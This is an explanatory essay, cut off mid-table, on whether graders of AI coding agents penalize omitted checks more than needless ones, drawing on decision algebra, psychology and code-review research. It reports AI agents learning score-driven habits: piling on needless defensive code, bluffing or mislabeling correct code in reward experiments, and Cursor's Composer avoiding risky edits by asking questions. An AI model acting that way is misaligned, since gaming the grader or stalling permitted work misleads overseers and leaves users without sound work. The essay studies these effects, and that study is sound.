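# Do reviewers penalize AI agents more for missing checks than for unnecessary ones?

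## How unequal penalties can teach an agent to add too much

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks. It uses a large language model to read a project's files, edit them and run commands until the job looks finished. Companies train these agents largely by scoring their work and adjusting the model toward whatever scored well. If the scoring penalizes a missing check more than an unnecessary one, the agent should drift toward adding checks, tests and explanations that nobody needs. It is not yet known whether graders score this way or whether agents' habits come from it, and some findings count against the idea. The mechanism itself can be explained with a little algebra, starting from a very small function.

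Say a website greets logged-in members. Members may leave their nickname blank, and the database then returns an empty value, which the programming language Python writes as `None`.

```python
# Version 1: lacks a check it needs
def greeting(user):
    return "Hello, " + user.nickname.strip()

# Version 2: has that check, plus one it doesn't need
def greeting(user):
    if user is None:
        return "Hello"
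    if user.nickname is None:
        return "Hello"
    return "Hello, " + user.nickname.strip()
```

Version 1 crashes when a member without a nickname opens the page. This affects the member first, then the engineer who has to work out what happened. Version 2 handles the blank nickname, but its first `if` guards against a missing user, and in this program the login code never calls the function without a user. A reviewer needs only a few seconds to read that guard. It causes more trouble for later readers, who will reasonably conclude that a user can be missing and may add more guards elsewhere. It can also hide a fault. If somebody breaks the login code next year, the page will still load with no user to greet, when it should fail where an engineer would see it.

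An *omission error* is leaving out something the task needed, such as a check, test or caveat, and an *addition error* is including something it did not need. Version 1 contains an omission error and version 2 an addition error. *Defensive elaboration* means adding checks, fallbacks, tests or explanations mainly to avoid blame for leaving them out.

Omission errors as small as the one in version 1 have taken down large services. In December 2025, Cloudflare engineers switched off an internal testing tool, which emptied a field that three lines of old code used without checking. For about 25 minutes, requests failed for customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic the company serves (Cloudflare, 2025). In June 2025, a Google Cloud service went into a crash loop around the world. Google traced the crash to blank fields in a policy record and a code change without proper error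 handling (quoted in Willison, 2025). The crash disrupted the code-hosting company GitLab for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Companies rarely publish incident reports about an unnecessary check that confused someone reading the code.

### Who scores the work, and how scores become habits

An agent usually hands over a *patch*, a set of changes to existing code. A *pull request* is a patch submitted to a project for review before it is merged. Four kinds of grader may judge the result, during training or afterwards. Human raters read it and score it or pick the better of two. A *model reviewer* is a language model that judges or comments on another system's output. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model checks one at a time. Tests run the code and return pass or fail.

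To use a rubric as a reward, a training method has to turn a list of criteria into a number. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, a model judge scores the report on each criterion, and the rubric's part of the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the report meets. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to coding, with a new rubric for each problem that covers which files matter, what kind of edit should be made, and whether the agent stays within a reasonable number of steps. Tests usually give no partial credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a patch either passes or fails on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark built from real software problems.

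*Reinforcement learning* can use any of these scores to shape an agent's behaviour. As Lockwood describes it, a model responds to a query, something scores the response, and training shifts the model toward responses that score higher. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes one widely used algorithm, GRPO, which draws a group of answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and reinforces the answers that score above it. If, among eight attempts at the greeting function, those with an extra guard score better on average than those without one, extra guards become more common, even if nobody asks for them and the agent has no view about whether they are good style.

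For qualities that no program can check, developers use *preference training*. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which response the raters would choose. The reward model then supplies the scores. A fault that raters overlook affects those scores only by accident, for instance because it correlates with response length.

### When adding a check pays

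Take an agent that can't tell whether the code needs a particular check. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *o* the cost of leaving out a needed check, and *a* the cost of adding a needless one, with right choices costing nothing. Leaving the check out then has an expected cost of p·o, and putting it in has an expected cost of (1 − p)·a. Adding is the cheaper choice when p·o is larger than (1 − p)·a, which rearranges to:

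p > a / (a + o)

If the penalty is 10 for a missing check and 1 for a needless one, an agent should add a check whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that sees a one-in-eight chance should therefore add the check, even though it will be needless seven times out of eight. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out this rule for classifiers whose mistakes carry unequal penalties, and gave the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Needless checks alone therefore don't prove that a grader is unfair, because even a perfectly fair grader would lead an agent to add some.

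The same arithmetic can teach a model to make fewer needless additions when they are penalized. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was at least 25%. They describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25% (the live version is more complicated). The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

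So far the grader sees everything. Real graders don't. Let *d_o* be the probability that the grader notices an omission error and *d_a* the probability that it notices an addition error. The agent pays only for errors the grader notices, so the two expected penalties become p·d_o·o and (1 − p)·d_a·a, and adding pays when:

p > d_a·a / (d_a·a + d_o·o)

Here is what that does to the 9% threshold, keeping o = 10 and a = 1 throughout. The detection rates are only illustrations.

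| Omissions noticed (d_o) | Additions noticed (d_a) | Add the check when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 33.3% |

If a grader overlooks half of the missing checks and half of the unnecessary ones, the threshold for adding a check stays the same. The threshold moves when the grader catches one kind of mistake more often than the other. If it catches 50% of missing checks but only 10% of unnecessary ones, the threshold falls to about 2%. If it never catches unnecessary checks, the agent gains by adding any check that has any chance of being useful. The bottom row shows the opposite case, where the agent leaves out checks it should have added.

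Lowering the threshold from 9% to 2% can more than triple the total harm. A program might have a hundred places where a check could go, each with a 3% chance of needing one. Under the 9% threshold, which reflects the real harm of each kind of mistake, the agent should add no checks and accept about three failures, for a total harm of 30. Under the 2% threshold, it adds all hundred checks, about 97 of them unnecessary, for a total harm of 97.

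Reviewers may overlook unnecessary checks more often than missing ones, because an unnecessary check is harder to prove. A single input that crashes the function proves that a check is missing, but proving that a check is unnecessary requires reading code outside the patch to confirm that no caller can trigger it. Missing checks can still go unnoticed. The faulty lines at Cloudflare went undetected for many years, and Google's region-by-region rollout never ran the code path that later failed.

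### Does training follow the rule?

Coding agents don't calculate *p* and apply a formula, so only experiments can show whether reinforcement learning brings them near the threshold. The closest experiments are about whether a model should answer a question or say that it doesn't know. In those experiments, an answer the model couldn't support corresponds to an unnecessary check.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of one small model on logic puzzles, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. In theory the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ at zero, which corresponds to d_a = 0 in the table, a baseless answer carried no penalty, so the model nearly always answered, and it got about 15% wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined mostly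 on the hard puzzles. At λ = 20 it stopped answering. Announcing the penalty without training on it had very little effect. When the same researchers told eleven leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models still almost never abstained.

Models can also use a confidence threshold that nobody gave them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was not told a threshold but still answered only when its confidence was above about 39%.

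Bottman and Oblomkov used a task closer to coding, in which models judged whether a Python function was correct or buggy. The reward was a fixed amount *b* for "correct", with no test run, and an amount *r* for "buggy" if the model supplied an input that made the function fail. On a buggy function, the model could bluff by answering "correct" for a certain *b*, or try for *r* with probability *p* of success, so honest answers should survive when p·r is larger than b. Across seven experimental conditions, two with code models and five with logic and arithmetic problems, no run with p·r above b ended in bluffing. In two conditions, models also stayed honest when p·r was somewhat below b, because their success rate rose during training.

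One of their results suggests that the rule should not be taken too literally. When p·r reached three times b, both code models began calling good code buggy, and they labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Answering "buggy" on a correct program could never earn a reward, so a model that weighed each case separately had no reason to do it. The reward for finding real bugs had also changed the models' answers on programs that had none. The experiment did not look at checks, but if checks work the same way, large rewards for needed guards would lead an agent to add guards even where a grader with unequal penalties gives them no advantage.

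Reinforcement learning doesn't inherently favour additions, and it can also teach an agent to omit too much. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on how users reacted to its work. Composer earned part of its reward from the edits it made and received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and its rate of editing dropped until the team noticed the trend and changed the reward. This is a more extreme case of the bottom row of the table, because omissions carried no penalty at all.

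### Justified asymmetry, severity and detection

Suppose an agent adds a check whenever there is at least a 2% chance of needing it. Three different situations would produce this behavior. Missing a check might really be fifty times as harmful as adding a needless one. It might instead be ten times as harmful, with a grader who sees both errors but docks fifty times as much for the missing check. Or the grader might dock ten times as much, matching the harm, but catch omissions five times as often as additions. Elkan makes the general point that a two-way decision depends on only a single number derived from its table of costs. Here that number is the ratio of d_o·o to d_a·a, which is the same in all three cases, so the agent's behavior reveals the ratio but not what produced it.

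Only two of those three situations involve a fault in the grader. From here on, *asymmetric penalty* means that a grader's expected penalty for one error exceeds its expected penalty for the other by more than the difference in actual harm justifies. If missing checks do fifty times as much damage as unnecessary ones, a fifty-to-one penalty is accurate and doesn't count as asymmetric.

To show a **justified asymmetry**, researchers would have to measure the harm both errors do in use, independently of any grader. Missing checks lead to outages and repairs, while unnecessary ones add reading time, maintenance and hidden faults. The Cloudflare and Google failures show that *o* can be enormous, but they are famous for that reason, and most missing checks never meet the empty value that would expose them. Adding a check is also not always the right remedy. Cloudflare's replacement for the faulty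 code is in Rust, whose strict types rule out this kind of mistake, and the error did not occur there. Sometimes *a* is substantial too. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes an instruction that tells an agent to harden its code because hidden tests will probe inputs it hasn't seen, and even that instruction warns that a check that rejects valid input is a new bug.

Testing for **unequal severity** requires a different experiment. Researchers would compare the marks reviewers give to two patches, one with a missing check and one with an unnecessary check, where both errors do equal harm. They would point out the error in each patch so that the marks don't depend on whether reviewers notice it.

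To test for **unequal detection**, researchers can plant known errors of both kinds in otherwise sound patches, without telling the graders, and count how many of each kind the graders find.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers partial evidence on how additions are penalized. It uses 200 pairs of coding tasks in which the two versions differ by a single fact, such as whether the program's own types already rule out an invalid input. When the fact is present, a particular precaution is needless, so the researchers can identify addition errors. Of the runs that contained such a precaution, 92.7% still passed the tests, compared with an average of about 94% for all runs on those versions, so the tests barely penalized the addition. Developers penalized it more heavily. Twenty of them rated a sample of passing runs on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.85 to runs without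 needless precautions and 2.58 to runs with them. They would have accepted 78% of the runs without needless precautions unchanged, but only 38% of the others.

For the tests, *d_a* was close to zero, but developers who looked closely penalized unnecessary actions heavily. The rating form also asked them to mark these actions, which must have made them easier to spot, so the 1.27 points are better evidence of how severe the penalty is than of what a hurried reviewer would catch. The developers rated no patches with missing checks, so the most important comparison, between the penalties for missing and unnecessary checks, remains open.

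Everyday observation can't separate these explanations either. Programmers complain about over-defensive agents, and one of them, Boris the Brave, suspects in *Good Software Doesn't Double Check* that reinforcement learning is the cause. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction against error handling for situations that can't arise. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' patches are longer than the reference solutions. But we would see the same things under a fair grader if omissions did serious harm. We would also see them if agents had picked up the habit by imitating cautious human code, or were bad at estimating *p*. To test whether the penalty causes the habit, someone has to train otherwise identical agents under graders that differ only in how they treat unnecessary additions, and count what the agents add.

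### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *p* as fixed, but an agent can often change it by investigating. Luo and colleagues list the kinds of fact that settle whether a check is needed: the data can be regenerated, calls arrive one at a time, an automated system already runs the full tests. Reading the callers of the greeting function would reduce the probability of a missing user to nearly zero. But investigating is worthwhile only if the answer might change the decision. An agent with a 9% threshold benefits from investigating when *p* starts at 30% and might drop to 5%. With a 2% threshold, it would add the check either way, so it has no reason to investigate. A lopsided penalty therefore weakens the incentive to find out what the code needs.

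The rule also penalizes each unnecessary check separately, as if the hundredth did no more harm than the first. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, argued against that assumption. Programmers at the time learned from textbooks to include redundant checks, on the theory that they could do no harm. Meyer answered that every such check adds software that can itself go wrong, which creates a reason for still more checks. If each of a hundred possible checks has a 12% chance of being needed, leaving them all out brings an expected penalty of 120 (twelve failures at 10 each) and adding them all brings 88, so the rule favours adding every one. But if the clutter raises the average harm of a needless check from 1 to 1.5, the total for adding them all is 132. The program is then worse off than with no checks at all, even though each addition looked right on its own, and a grader who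 judges one patch at a time will never see the total.

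## Omission bias, and when people blame inaction more

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm that someone lets happen as less bad than the same harm caused by an action, which psychologists call a *commission*. On the face of it, skipping a needed check is an omission and adding an unnecessary one is a commission, so graders with ordinary human instincts should be more lenient about the skipped check. If they are harsher about it, something about reviewing work must cancel or reverse the usual bias.

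### The founding experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 out of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine removes that risk, but its side effects sometimes kill. Twenty subjects marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children they would accept and still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5 in 10,000, and it was similar for a question about supporting a law requiring vaccination.

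In another version of the problem, the vaccine had no side effects but failed to protect some children, who then died of flu. Subjects would now accept about 7 deaths in 10,000. The outcome for the child is the same in both versions, so people were bothered by the possibility that the vaccination itself would kill the child.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to rate a character's immorality in two versions of a story. John, a club tennis player, is about to face a professional, Ivan, who is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the house salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while Ivan orders it himself, hoping in both cases that Ivan will be ill. Of the students, 65% rated silence as less bad than the recommendation, and one rated it as worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies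 to the police or says nothing, 68% rated silence as less bad. Among students who drew this distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

The subjects may have thought the silent John wanted the result less. To rule that out, a second experiment had John about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it. Thirty-three of 36 subjects agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. The effect still appeared, but in a smaller share of people, though the question format had also changed.

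Omission bias was weaker again when subjects had to choose a course of action themselves. Forty-eight people compared a medical treatment with a 15% risk of brain damage with doing nothing, which carried a 20% risk. They preferred doing nothing, the riskier option, in 13% of comparisons. When the two risks were swapped, they preferred the riskier treatment in only 2%. Ritov and Baron wrote that most subjects in both sets of studies showed no bias, which fits these treatment choices better than it fits the tennis story.

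Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the blame result using the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. This time each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare John's silence with his recommendation. This is closer to a reviewer's position, since reviewers usually see only one version of a patch. People still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission, by 0.45 and 0.47 standard deviations in the two stories.

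Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found a similar average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and they found some signs that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, which counts against the hypothesis about graders, because a grader judges someone else's conduct.

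Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed that the vaccination studies show a general preference for inaction. Jamison and colleagues summarize two criticisms, neither of which applies to the tennis story: critics thought vaccination was too loaded a subject for a fair test, and that balancing death rates was a confusing way to ask people whether they would vaccinate.

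### When the leniency weakens or reverses

People who judge the silent John less harshly mostly say that he caused less of the harm. Of the 26 subjects in the first tennis experiment who showed the bias and answered the questions about causation clearly, 22 gave his smaller causal role as a good reason for judging him less harshly.

A coding agent has less of that excuse when it writes new code. If it writes the greeting function without the check for a blank nickname, it has written the line that crashes, and a reviewer will probably see a broken function rather than a failure to act. The excuse works better when an agent edits an old file and leaves a missing check as it found it. Omission bias would then predict that reviewers are much more lenient about checks missing from existing code than about checks missing from code the agent wrote. Researchers could test this by planting the same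 fault in both kinds of code.

The gap between blame for acts and blame for omissions also narrows when someone has a duty to act. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) wrote stories about harmful acts, such as lying, and matching omissions, such as deliberately withholding the truth. The stories varied in whether the two people were friends or strangers, and whether one was the other's superior. Subjects judged the act worse than the omission, but the difference was smaller when the role carried more responsibility. An agent that has been asked to make a feature work has a clear duty, so reviewers will probably be less lenient toward its omissions.

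Even when the gap is smaller, people still judge omissions more leniently than actions. There is less evidence that duty reverses the gap, so that people blame inaction more. Ritov and Baron mention a 1989 experiment they ran with Hodes, which found the opposite bias when the decision maker was in a position of responsibility. The meta-analysis found some indication that responsibility matters, but the result depended on the statistical model, and there were too few studies for a firm conclusion.

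The reviewer can be held responsible too. In *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) told 209 people about a company that saves money by using a cheaper spare part. In one version, the part raises the company's emissions. People blamed the manager more than the technician even when the technician had made the decision, although in that case they rated the two about equally responsible for causing the harm. The story concerns an act rather than an omission, so it can't show omission bias reversing. It does suggest that if an agent's patch crashes, colleagues may well blame the developer who approved it. An unnecessary guard will seldom get anyone into trouble, so the reviewer has a selfish reason to look harder for missing checks.

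A previous failure can make inaction look worse than action. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) pointed out that earlier experiments had presented decisions in isolation, although real decisions are often responses to earlier outcomes. In one of their stories, two football coaches have each lost a match. One changes his team for the next game, the other keeps the same players, and both lose again. Readers expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing. When the previous result was good, or the story didn't mention one, they expected more regret from the coach who changed his team.

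A bug report describes a previous bad outcome, so someone reviewing a bug fix may judge an agent harshly for doing too little. That wouldn't apply to a new feature or a routine cleanup, where nothing has gone wrong yet. Regret also differs from blame. Jamison and colleagues found that people judged the harmful act to be more immoral but expected the person who did nothing to feel more regret, so findings about regret don't show which agent a reviewer will mark down.

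In some jobs, people expect action. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, studied 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers dived left or right about 94% of the time. They saved a third of the kicks when they stayed in the middle, but only 14% when they dived left and 13% when they dived right. Bar-Eli and colleagues explained that the norm is for goalkeepers to dive, so letting in a goal feels worse when they stand still. This is *action bias*, a preference for doing something even when doing nothing would work better. However, the one-third figure is based on only about 18 kicks, and strikers would stop aiming at the middle if goalkeepers usually stayed there.

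Office and factory work seems to have a similar norm. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) included a case about production processes. Subjects thought it better to change the process than to leave it alone, as long as the decision maker didn't know the outcome or knew that it was an improvement. When the decision maker learned that the other option would have turned out even better, subjects judged changing the process worse than leaving it alone.

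Code review usually resembles the case where the change got the better rating. The reviewer sees a patch that has an extra guard and passes its tests. Nobody maintains a version without the guard for a year, so nobody finds out that it would have been better.

Reviewers may give an agent credit for an unnecessary check. In Baron and Ritov (1994), *Reference points and omission bias*, 62 students compared two investors who ended up with the same profit or loss, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the rejected option would have paid more, 68% thought the investor who kept the shares would feel better about the result. When the investors had ended up with the better option, only 39% thought so, and a small majority chose the one who switched. People seem to blame actions more than inaction when the result is bad, and to give actions somewhat more credit when it is good.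 The students were judging how the investors would feel, but if reviewers judge agents the same way, they might see an unnecessary check that does no visible damage as diligence.

Of the conditions that increase blame for inaction, duty and the expectation of action apply to almost any task given to an agent, while a previous failure applies mainly to bug fixes. But none of the experiments shows a reviewer punishing a missing check more than an equally harmful unnecessary one. The expectation of action also applies most naturally to the patch as a whole, since an agent that returns an empty patch has failed. It is less clear whether anyone expects each additional check, such as a fourth guard clause.

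### Overlooking what could be removed

Even a reviewer with no bias in blame might let unnecessary code through, because they never think of removing it. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) gave people a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single brick at one corner. Participants could earn a dollar for making it strong enough to hold a heavy brick above a toy figure, minus ten cents for each brick they added. The best solution was to remove the corner brick, which cost nothing and let the roof sit on the layer below. Only 41% of participants did this, compared with 61% when the instructions also said that removing bricks was free.

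Adams and colleagues found the same tendency outside the laboratory. When a new university president asked for suggestions for improvement, only 11% involved getting rid of something.

The Lego result suggests that many people were willing to remove pieces but hadn't thought of it. But they may also have taken the reminder to mean that removal was allowed. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) replied in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* that the wording of such instructions can itself steer people toward adding. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) later found that the tendency varied with age, culture and task, so the Lego percentages won't necessarily hold for other people or tasks.

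In a commentary published alongside the original experiments, Meyvis and Yoon (2021) suggested why people might think of removing something but still not do it. People may expect less credit for removing something than for adding something, assume that what exists is there for a reason, or dislike wasting the effort that went into it. These reasons seem at least as strong for software as for Lego. An engineer who deletes a guard has to be confident that nothing depends on it, and will be blamed for the crash if something does.

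A reviewer who never thinks about removing anything won't notice an unnecessary guard, and one who notices it but is reluctant to object will penalize it only lightly. Asking "could anything here be removed?" should help the first reviewer but do little for the second, who might need evidence that the guard is never used.

In the ParanoiaEval experiment, developers marked patches down heavily for needless precautions when the rating form asked them to look for these. It seems that reviewers who let such clutter pass do so more because nobody prompted them to look for it than because they like it, though some raters may also favor longer answers for other reasons.

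Subtraction neglect is limited evidence here because Adams and colleagues studied people who were making changes, while a reviewer judges changes that someone else has made. A patch highlights a newly added guard, which should make it easier to question than the existing parts that participants in the study could have removed. The effect probably applies more directly to old code that an agent or a reviewer could have deleted and didn't.

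### What doctors do when patients can sue

Doctors, unlike participants in the laboratory studies, face a real threat of blame at work. A doctor who fails to order a scan and misses a tumor may be sued, but one who orders a scan that finds nothing rarely is, and usually doesn't pay for the scan. *Defensive medicine* is care that doctors provide, or avoid, mainly to protect themselves from liability.

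Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields where lawsuits were common, and 93% said they practiced defensive medicine. Of those who gave details about their most recent defensive act, 43% described a scan or other imaging that the patient didn't need. The doctors were reporting their own motives during a heated political argument about malpractice insurance, so the percentages are better evidence that defensive medicine exists than of how much there is.

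Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured how patients' ability to sue affects the care they receive in the US military health system. During the period they studied, active-duty service members treated in military hospitals could not sue over negligent care. Their family members could sue after treatment in the same hospitals, and anyone treated in a civilian hospital could sue too. Frakes and Gruber compared the care these groups received and also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower where patients could not sue, and the researchers found no measurable harm to patients' health.

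This is the closest real-world parallel to an agent under an asymmetric penalty. Doctors did more when they could be blamed, and the extra care had no detectable benefit. But the parallel is loose. Frakes and Gruber called their evidence suggestive, and their 5% covers all spending on hospital stays, not only tests. Patients can sue over a botched operation as well as a missed diagnosis, so the figure doesn't isolate the fear of omissions. It may also be too low, since a doctor who treats soldiers and their families in the same week is unlikely to treat the two groups very differently.

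Even so, liability explains only about 5% of hospital spending, although it is one of the most serious forms of professional blame doctors face. Fear of omission penalties would need to affect agents more strongly than this to explain most of their surplus code.

Liability also makes doctors do less. In the Pennsylvania survey, 42% had cut back their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems. Cursor's coding agent similarly learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. People who expect blame choose the option least likely to bring it. That is often ordering another test, but when acting is penalized, it is avoiding the work.

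### Omission bias in language models

Model reviewers learn from human writing and human ratings, so they might inherit either tendency. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of Americans. The models favored inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers compared models before and after they were fine-tuned into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases.

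If that last point is right, developers' own training pushed these models toward doing less, at least in moral dilemmas. This matters for the hypothesis about agents because it would mean that training on human preferences doesn't inherently push models toward action.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who can end its suffering waits for the driver's word. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver steps in. The model has to answer yes or no to acting in each version. A model that wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Two noes mean that the model chose inaction both times, at the price of opposite outcomes for the deer, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. Two yeses count as action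 bias. Here are six of the thirteen models they tested:

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

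Within each of three model families, the larger model showed less omission bias. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. Three of the thirteen models in the table leaned toward action instead. The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, which would show even less omission bias if the trend with size continues.

The rates are also higher than they would be on an ordinary set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. Across the eight models in their main test, omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random draw from the full pool.

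The benchmark also can't distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward saying "no", because "no" is the answer for inaction in both versions of every dilemma. Cheung and colleagues had already found that most of their models were biased toward saying "no".

In code review, a lean toward answering "no" would be very different from a preference for inaction. If a model leans toward "no" and a company asks it, "Is this patch ready to merge?", it will reject too much, including correct work. If the company asks, "Does this patch need changes?", the same lean makes it approve too much. The effect of a real preference for inaction is just as hard to predict, because leaving the patch alone and withholding approval are both kinds of inaction for the reviewer.

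Small changes to the prompt also changed the results substantially. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, while action bias rose from 6% to 14%. When they asked the models to imagine the situation with the default reversed before answering, omission bias rose to 57%, reaching 96% for the smaller Llama model. Because the bias depends so much on the prompt, it is unlikely to carry over to a task with entirely different instructions.

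The task is also different. In the dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, the model has to decide what it would do itself. A model reviewer judges what another system has already done, often against tests and a specification, and its instructions usually tell it to look for problems. A model that favors inaction in the dilemmas could therefore still penalize missing checks as a reviewer.

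## How human code reviewers treat missing and surplus code

Reviewers can't penalize an unnecessary check they don't notice. If they do notice it, they may ignore it or ask the agent to remove it, and they may merge the patch in either case. The expected penalty for an error therefore depends on how likely reviewers are to notice it, how likely they are to object if they do, and how much an objection lowers the patch's chance of acceptance.

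Suppose reviewers notice 30% of both missing and unnecessary checks, but object to 90% of the missing checks they notice and only 30% of the unnecessary ones. If each objection lowers the agent's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, a missing check lowers it by 5.4 points on average and an unnecessary one by 1.8. An experiment that measured only how often reviewers notice each kind of check would show no difference between them.

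### What reviewers notice

Formal code review goes back to IBM in the 1970s. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described inspections in which a team of about four people worked through a program and recorded each error as missing, wrong or extra. Missing and extra errors correspond closely to errors of omission and addition.

IBM's teams had far more help finding missing logic than extra logic. Fagan printed part of a checklist for logic errors in program designs, with 14 questions about what might be missing, four about what might be wrong, and one about what might be extra, which asks whether every block in the design is necessary. He wrote that people must be "taught or prompted to find errors effectively", so the checklist probably influenced what the teams found. In one project at the insurance company Aetna, about half of the errors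 inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. Having more questions about missing logic may have been sensible if missing logic was more common in these designs or did more damage.

Two entries in Fagan's sample list of errors concern the same line of a program that handles names. One is a redundant check for a space, which the inspectors classed as extra. The other is a failure to allow for a period in a last name, which they classed as wrong, though it could as easily count as missing. They graded both as minor, so they treated the needless check no more leniently than the input the program couldn't handle. One example can't show how inspectors behave in general.

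A reviewer working alone misses most errors of any kind. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), a single person inspecting code would catch only 20% to 40% of the errors, and the best results come from reading no more than about 100 lines an hour. A reviewer's silence about a particular check is therefore weak evidence of approval.

Missing code is especially hard to find when people start from the existing lines. In an experiment from the 1980s, students and professional programmers searched small programs for faults. Of those who designed tests to run every existing line, 44% found none of the omissions. People who read the code or tested it against its specification found more. A specification lists what the program should do, so a reviewer can check each item to see what is missing, but few projects list what the program shouldn't contain. The experiment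 didn't test whether people overlook needless code more often than missing code, because every fault made the program misbehave.

Reviewers often need to know code outside the patch to recognize a needless check. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. This low figure fits the idea that reviewers don't often give the kind of evidence that would prove a check unnecessary. However, the study's method misses many such references, and reviewers also mention outside code for other reasons, such as pointing out a convention the agent should follow.

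### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers have long commented more on code's readability than on whether it works. Mäntylä and Lassenius found in 2009 that most defects raised in industrial and student reviews affected how easy the code was to understand and change. According to Farrag's summary, Beller and colleagues reported in 2014 that such changes also outnumbered functional ones in reviews at two open-source projects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a similar finding by Bacchelli and Bird that style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent dominated review comments, even though catching defects was a primary reason for reviewing code.

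This history counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that reviewers care only about what is missing. But the old categories also include comments that aren't about surplus code, such as requests for clearer variable names, so we can't use them to tell how often reviewers objected to surplus code.

The same difficulty affects research on agents. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted 19,007 comments on pull requests by five coding agents into twelve themes. A language model did the sorting, and its labels matched a human's on 79% of a test sample. Comments about missing things and comments about needless things can fall under the same theme, as these invented examples show:

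| Theme | Share of comments | Something is missing | Something is needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and correctness | 38.5% | "This crashes if the nickname is blank." | "The login code already rules this out." |
| Restructuring and redundancy | 14% | "This needs a shared helper." | "Nothing calls this function." |
| Documentation | 11.4% | "Explain what this setting does." | "This comment repeats the code." |
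| Reverts | 10% | "Put back the check you deleted." | "Undo this unrelated change." |
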